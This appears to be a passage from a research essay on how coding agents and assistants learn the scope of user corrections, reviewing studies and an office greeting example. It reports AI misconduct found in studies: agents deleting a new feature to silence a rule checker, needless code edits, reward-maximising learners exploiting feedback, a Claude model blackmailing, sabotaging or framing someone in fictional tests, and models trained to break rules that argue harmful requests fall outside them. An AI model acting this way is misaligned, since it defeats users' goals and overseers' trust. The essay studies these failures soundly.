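The current version of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label each prompt by whether the user was correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions are included.

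Coding agents thus receive plenty of corrections, as toddlers do. But some, such as "the tests still fail", report a failure without implying a norm, so only some of the corrections could teach an agent how a project does things. Baumann and colleagues don't separate the two kinds.

The count depends heavily on the definition. In command-line sessions, Tang and colleagues found about one episode of misalignment per 20 turns, although some of those sessions came from SWE-chat. They count a series of complaints about the same problem as one episode and discard doubtful cases, whereas Baumann and colleagues label every prompt. A developer who objects four times to the same mistake could therefore add four to Baumann and colleagues' count but only one to Tang and colleagues'.

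Corrections to agents also tend to come later than corrections to toddlers. Mothers usually intervened before the child had finished, but users interrupted the agent in only about 4.5% of turns. In the other turns, the agent may have read files, edited several of them and written a summary before the user responded. A correction like "No, not like that" could then refer to any of these steps.

Agents could find out more by asking, but Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. That rate may be too low, since the amount of pushback suggests that agents sometimes need to ask, though asking first would not have prevented every failure.

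### Rules written down in advance

Developers can put a project's rules in an instruction file instead of correcting an agent repeatedly. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, often called AGENTS.md. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes these files as a way to align agents with "project-specific norms and expectations".

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files such as AGENTS.md help coding agents. Four combinations of agent and model attempted 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files, working with no file, with the developers' file and with a model-generated file. The developers' files raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the generated files lowered it by about 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant,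 but the difference between the two kinds of file was significant (p = 0.038). The generated files also raised costs by 23% on these tasks, because agents explored more and ran more tests.

The agents did seem to respond to the files, though. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Part of that gap could be because projects that mention uv are the ones set up for it. But agents also used such tools more when they had a file than when they did the same tasks without one.

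These results seem to conflict with the study by Tang and colleagues, in which the most common complaint was that agents broke explicit constraints. Both can be true, partly because Tang and colleagues counted only failures. The instructions also differ. "Use uv" names a command that the agent needs anyway, while "don't ask me for confirmation" requires it to suppress a habit throughout a long session. Gloaguen and colleagues mostly measured the first kind.

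Gloaguen and colleagues also scored agents on whether the code passed its tests, which may not depend on a project's norms. An office assistant could likewise learn to write "Dear Mr Hall" without getting any better at answering Mr Hall's question. They conclude that the files are useful for specifying non-standard practices, which fits the experiment in which written notes helped agents follow more of a project's norms.

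A written rule still needs to specify when it applies. Some of the extra cost may come from instructions that apply to every task by default. If a file includes an instruction to run the full set of tests, a careful agent will run them even after correcting a spelling mistake in a comment.

### What the logs leave out

A log of conversations contains only the objections that people typed. Tang and colleagues exclude cases in which a developer silently rejected the agent's work or edited the code directly. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of agent-written code reached the project's saved history, and most of the rest was code that users chose not to keep. Some of these deletions were probably silent corrections, like the supervisor's strike-out, while others may have been experiments that the user never meant to keep.

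Users who give up are also hard to count. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculated that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned, scored zero and were missing from the dataset, the true average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. Nobody knows the real share. Both datasets also come from developers who chose to make their sessions public, and they may be more patient with agents than most people, or more skilled at correcting them.

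Some norms never come up in corrections because something prevents the violation. Parents install baby gates, so a toddler may hear little about the stairs, and a company can block an agent from deleting files without telling it why. Other people's objections may also be missing from the agent's conversation with its user. A colleague who dislikes how the agent describes its changes might complain in a code review instead, or say nothing.

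Complaint logs are a particularly poor record of overgeneralisation, because users are less likely to notice it than a repeated mistake. Tang and colleagues used seven categories, none of which covers an agent that applied an earlier correction too widely.

There is much less evidence outside software. There seems to be no comparable public record of staff at, say, a law firm or a hospital correcting an assistant, and of how it behaved the following week. Among the examples Tang and colleagues give, the closest to office work involves a set of slides. The developer asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape, and the agent took this as a complaint and changed the format. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in landscape. The published excerpt ends there, so it doesn't show whether the agent treated the next "why" as a question.

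## How to give feedback that is learned at the right scope

The mothers and developers in those records usually didn't say how broadly they meant a correction to apply. Saying so takes a few words, and other changes to a correction might help too. Researchers have tested some of these changes on language models and others only on people, and the case for the rest comes from theory.

### Rewards and punishments as messages

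Suppose an owner wants their dog to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds, and gives it a biscuit for each step along the path towards the house. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to compare two ways of learning from feedback.

One kind of learner tries to collect as much reward as possible. It chooses the action with the highest value:

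value of an action = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the house is four steps away, a dog that walks straight there earns four biscuits and then no more. A dog that paces back and forth on the path earns another biscuit every two steps for as long as it continues, so if later rewards count enough, it never goes inside.

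The other kind of learner treats each biscuit as evidence of what the owner wants:

P(intended behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | intended behaviour) × P(intended behaviour)

If the owner wanted the dog to pace, steps away from the house would earn biscuits too. They don't, so this dog concludes that it should keep walking towards the house.

Ho and colleagues found that people teach as if they had the second kind of learner. They asked 39 people to respond to single steps by cartoon dogs, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Of these, 36 gave feedback that a reward-maximising dog could exploit by going round in circles. In a later experiment, 180 people trained virtual dogs that learned as they went. They could teach the whole task to dogs that treated feedback as a message. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path but mostly failed to go inside the house,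 and their trainers didn't cut the rewards that the dogs were exploiting. A simulated teacher that saved its large reward for arrival at the house could train every kind of dog.

People seem to understand punishment in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys a message.

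Ordinary feedback can encourage the wrong behaviour when developers turn it into a training reward. If a supervisor thanks the assistant whenever it changes "Hi" to "Dear", a reward-maximising assistant could earn more thanks by writing "Hi" first and then changing it. A model that instead receives the thanks as text in its context can at least infer what the supervisor meant.

A threatened penalty can also be misunderstood. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes tests with three phrasings of a rule and four levels of financial enforcement. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. Some results resembled a known effect in people, who may break a rule more often after a small fine is introduced because they treat the fine as a price.

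### Six changes to a correction

The table grades six changes by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Change | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State the scope | Tested on models, but together with other changes | Probably helps |
| Give the reason | Tested on models | Helps in some kinds of training, but not when added to stored rules |
| Add a nearby case where the rule doesn't apply | Tested on models in training; inferred from theory for a single correction | Limits overgeneralisation in training |
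| Say whether the rule is shared or a personal taste | Tested only on people, and indirectly | Affects what children treat as a norm |
| Have the model state the rule it inferred | Tested on models, but the benefit of a person's check is inferred | Can reveal a wrong scope, but doesn't ensure compliance |
| Have the model ask | Tested on models | The answers help, but most questions miss |

### Stating the rule and its scope

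Rules with an explicit scope did best in the coding test by Zhou and colleagues, but a checker was also running, so the wording may not explain the whole result. Vahdat and Vaezipoor report similar evidence from 12 of their scenarios, in which a correction applied only under some condition, such as when the customer was a large company. Agents complied 53% of the time when they used a simple search over past sessions, and 95% of the time when they used the full system, which rewrites corrections as direct instructions and keeps their conditions.

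They also ran 54 scenarios with the original conversation still in the agent's context. Agents complied 69% of the time when they had only the conversation and 90% when they also had the rewritten rules. Some of this gain came from lessons the system had drawn from failed tool calls, which no user had mentioned. Still, it suggests that an agent can have a correction in its context and not act on it because of the form it is in.

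Making a correction clearer doesn't have to make it longer. The rewritten rules added an average of 159 tokens (words or parts of words) to each request, compared with 1,705 for the passages that the simple search retrieved.

### What agents do when told they broke a rule

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested how coding agents respond to specific feedback. She planted 31 violations in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Some broke rules that the code doesn't reveal, such as which parts of a program may depend on which others. In one condition, agents had to review each change and fix any problems themselves. In the other, a commercial checker reported where each violation was and what a repair should achieve, but not how to write it. The checker also warned agents if they deleted a file that the change had added.

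| Model | Repaired without help | Repaired with the checker | Deleted the feature without help | Deleted it with the checker but no deletion warning | Deleted it with the full checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 25% | 23% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 35% | 14% | 0% |

The checker helped most with rules that the agents would otherwise have had to discover. Without help, they fixed nearly all the problems visible in the code, but succeeded in only 5 to 19 of 45 attempts to fix violations of architecture rules. With the checker, they succeeded in 35 to 45. A general review by GitHub Copilot, which had no list of the project's rules, didn't significantly raise the repair rate for either model tested with it.

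The deletions show that an agent can obey a correction and still defeat its purpose. Deleting a new feature stops it from breaking a rule, but the user also loses the feature. Likewise, an assistant told only that "Hi Sam!" is unacceptable could send the email with no greeting. It helps to say what should stay as well as what should change.

A proposed change once broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five attempts, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired all four every time without help. The two larger models changed the function itself, which fixed every call. A precise correction can therefore make a weaker model undergeneralise, because the model treats the example as a complete list.

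Vague instructions caused the opposite problem. When agents working alone reviewed five changes with no violations, Haiku edited the code needlessly in 64% of attempts and Sonnet in all of them. Fable edited it in 80% and deleted the feature in the rest. When the checker reported no violations, no agent changed anything.

Wynter works for the company that makes the checker. The two groups also had different instructions, and agents with the checker could make a second attempt. The gains are large enough that specific feedback probably helped, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of learning the rule from that of learning where the violation was.

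### Reasons against bare rules

Giving the reason for a norm seems like a natural way to convey its scope, since a norm's purpose often shows which cases it covers. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) try to explain any rules they want Claude to follow.

Anthropic gives two reasons for relying more on Claude's judgment than on strict rules. It considers Claude highly capable, so it wants to trust Claude's judgment as it would an experienced professional's. It also thinks good judgment and a few well-understood rules generalise better than unexplained constraints. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help during emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

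Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that clear rules make behaviour more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to talk a model out of behaving well. Anthropic therefore keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

These are reasons to choose a method, but they don't show that it works. Anthropic reminds readers that its models don't always behave as it intends.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It behaved badly 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this to 15%. When the answers in the examples also tended to discuss the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much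 smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas.

This is good evidence that developers should include reasons in some training data. It is weaker evidence about a supervisor's one-line correction, because the model was trained on thousands of examples, and the reasons concerned ethics, which it had already learned a great deal about. A greeting norm may have no deeper reason than office custom.

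Other tests found little or no benefit from giving reasons. Adding a reason to each stored rule didn't help any of the models that Vahdat and Vaezipoor tried. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on three versions of the same five rules. One version gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the model's constitution assigned them, and the third based them on American interests. They then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. All three models learned to break them, and the reasons made little difference to how often the models gave harmful answers or cheated on coding tasks.

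The models also became good at arguing that a rule didn't cover the case at hand. After training that rewarded answers to harmful requests, 92% of their harmful answers came after reasoning of this kind, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. In one case, a model called a shiv "just a small weapon". Including a value-based reason made little difference to how often models argued this way. The test is harsh, because an office would not normally reward its assistant for breaking rules, and rather narrow, because the researchers trained only one model on each version.

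The results differ partly because a reason can motivate a learner to follow a rule and can also show which cases the rule covers. "America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI" might motivate a model to avoid harm, but it hardly helps the model decide whether a particular request is harmful. A better test of scope would give models a correction that fits two rules, add a reason that favours one of them, and check how the models respond in cases where the rules require different responses.

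Evidence from other kinds of training is also mixed. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), models were trained on documents about a charter with seven rules, then on examples of only five of them. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in one model, but only from 26% to 37% in another. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that training on explanations improved generalisation to new language tasks, but *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations sometimes made models perform worse.

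Some advice to give reasons is inferred from theory rather than from tests on models. For example, *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends including a rationale with every rule for AI agents, citing research on how people comply with rules at work. The recommendation may still turn out to be right.

A reason can also change a rule's scope. Suppose the supervisor explains that clients get "Dear" because they pay for a professional service. The assistant might then write "Hi" to a client on a free trial, or remove every joke from client emails because jokes seem unprofessional, neither of which the supervisor intended. It is safer to state the scope first and add a reason only if it implies the same scope.

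### Adding a case where the rule does not apply

In the C3PO experiments, examples of requests that the feedback didn't cover greatly reduced overgeneralisation, but a model had to generate many of them. The argument for adding a counterexample to a single correction comes from Bayes' rule. For example, "'Hi' is still fine for colleagues" immediately rules out the possibility that the correction applies to everyone.

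The most useful exempt case is one close to the rule's boundary. If the supervisor says that "Hi" is fine in a birthday message to a friend, the assistant could still think that everyone at work should get "Dear". Saying that "Hi" is fine in a message to a colleague about a client's account rules out more misreadings, because that message differs from a client email mainly in its recipient.

The assistant might treat the exempt case as the only exception, as Haiku treated the one reported call as the only mistake. The assistant might then start writing "Dear" to suppliers because the supervisor mentioned only colleagues. Saying "for example, colleagues" might help, but this too is only an inference.

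### A shared rule or a personal taste

The experiments on generic statements suggest that children treat a statement about a group differently from one about an individual. A supervisor could likewise say "I prefer 'Dear'" or "we use 'Dear' here", but these experiments don't show whether a model would apply the two differently.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system records who made each correction. When stored rules conflict, it follows the current user's rule if there is one. Otherwise, it follows the rule with the most corrections behind it, or neither if there is no clear majority. In a scenario with three users, the full system scored 100% and the simple search scored 0%.

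This works well for tastes, but a system can't infer from two conflicting corrections about greetings that one reflects an office norm and the other a habit from a previous job. Someone has to tell it, and it has to store that information with the rule.

### Checking the rule that the model inferred

A supervisor can also ask the assistant to state the rule it has inferred before saving it. It is much easier to notice that a rule is too broad or too narrow by reading it than by reading the emails the assistant writes the following week.

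*AIR* (2026) gives examples of mistakes that such a check could catch. GPT-5 wrote safety rules for agents from descriptions of particular incidents. The rules worked well overall, but some were too narrow and others too abstract. A rule that checks for "put metal fork in microwave" would miss other dangerous objects, while a rule that microwaves may cause fires would raise too many false alarms. The paper recommends having people check and correct such rules. That is sensible, but the results don't show how many bad rules people would catch.

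An agent can also state a rule correctly and still not follow it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes agents that played poker by a simple rule, which compared their chance of winning with the cost of staying in the hand. In 13.9% of decisions, an agent restated the rule correctly but then departed from it, nearly always by playing more cautiously. Telling the agents to apply the rule mechanically reduced the rate to 6.8%.

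A mechanical instruction would be risky while a rule's scope is still a guess, because if the guess is wrong, the assistant would apply the wrong rule more reliably. It makes more sense once someone has confirmed the scope.

### Asking when the scope is unclear

Agents rarely ask about standing rules unprompted, and when they do, they often ask about the wrong thing. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 20 simulated users, who had 284 unstated rules between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. During ordinary tasks, an agent could ask about rules that might matter later. It then had to act alone in a test while the user was offline.

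Agents handled 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks correctly when they weren't told to ask questions, and 82.5% to 96.7% when the researchers gave them the relevant rule. Telling agents to ask one question per session made little difference because, among the seven models that complied, only 6% to 10% of questions matched one of the user's rules. On average, a user answered about 28 questions for the agent to discover about two of the user's 14 rules. Most people would find that tiresome, and Wu and colleagues warn that such questions could also become intrusive.

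When a question did uncover a rule, these seven models followed that rule in 70% to 87% of the later tasks.

An assistant that has just received a correction already knows which behaviour is at issue, so it can ask "Is that for all clients, or just Sam?" instead of guessing what the user might care about. Wu and colleagues didn't test such questions, so the expected benefit is an inference.

The greeting example shows when such a question would be worth asking. Suppose the rule covers either clients only or everyone, and the assistant plans to follow the client rule. It sends 80 messages a week to colleagues, so the expected number of wrong greetings per week is 80 times the probability that the rule covers everyone. If the two rules start out equally likely and the supervisor reads only client mail, that probability stays at 1/2. The assistant should then expect 40 wrong greetings a week,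 which clearly justifies a question. If the supervisor reads everything and has made four corrections, all to client messages, the probability falls to 1/626, or about one wrong greeting every eight weeks. The question would then probably annoy the supervisor more than the mistakes would.

### The greeting correction in three versions

Suppose the office does have a norm of formal greetings in emails to clients. Instead of silently striking out "Hi Sam!", the supervisor could write any of these:

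- **Short version (9 words):** Open emails to clients with "Dear" and their surname.
- **Version with exempt cases (25 words):** Open emails to clients with "Dear" and their surname. "Hi" is still fine for colleagues, and the rest of a client email can stay informal.
- **Full version (38 words):** Open emails to clients with "Dear" and their surname. "Hi" is still fine for colleagues, and the rest of a client email can stay informal. This is an office rule, so it applies whoever the email is from.

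The table shows which candidate rules each correction leaves open.

| Candidate rule | Strike-out alone | Short version | With exempt cases | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclamation marks in greetings | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| No informal greetings to Sam | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| No informal greetings to clients with open complaints | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
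| No informal greetings to anyone | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| No informality at all | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| No informal greetings to clients in this supervisor's own emails | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| No informal greetings to clients, whoever sends the email | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The short version eliminates the rule about exclamation marks and the rules that cover only some clients. It still allows the rule about everyone, since an office that is formal with everyone is also formal with clients. A person would usually assume that the supervisor mentioned clients for a reason. A model might not, since models in the C3PO experiments often applied feedback in the prompt beyond its scope, so the 16 extra words in the next version are probably worth writing.

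The assistant could propose the full version after the strike-out, and the supervisor could correct it rather than write it from scratch. That version still wouldn't settle what to do about a former client, or a client copied in on an internal thread. The assistant could ask when the first such email comes up and add the answer to the rule.
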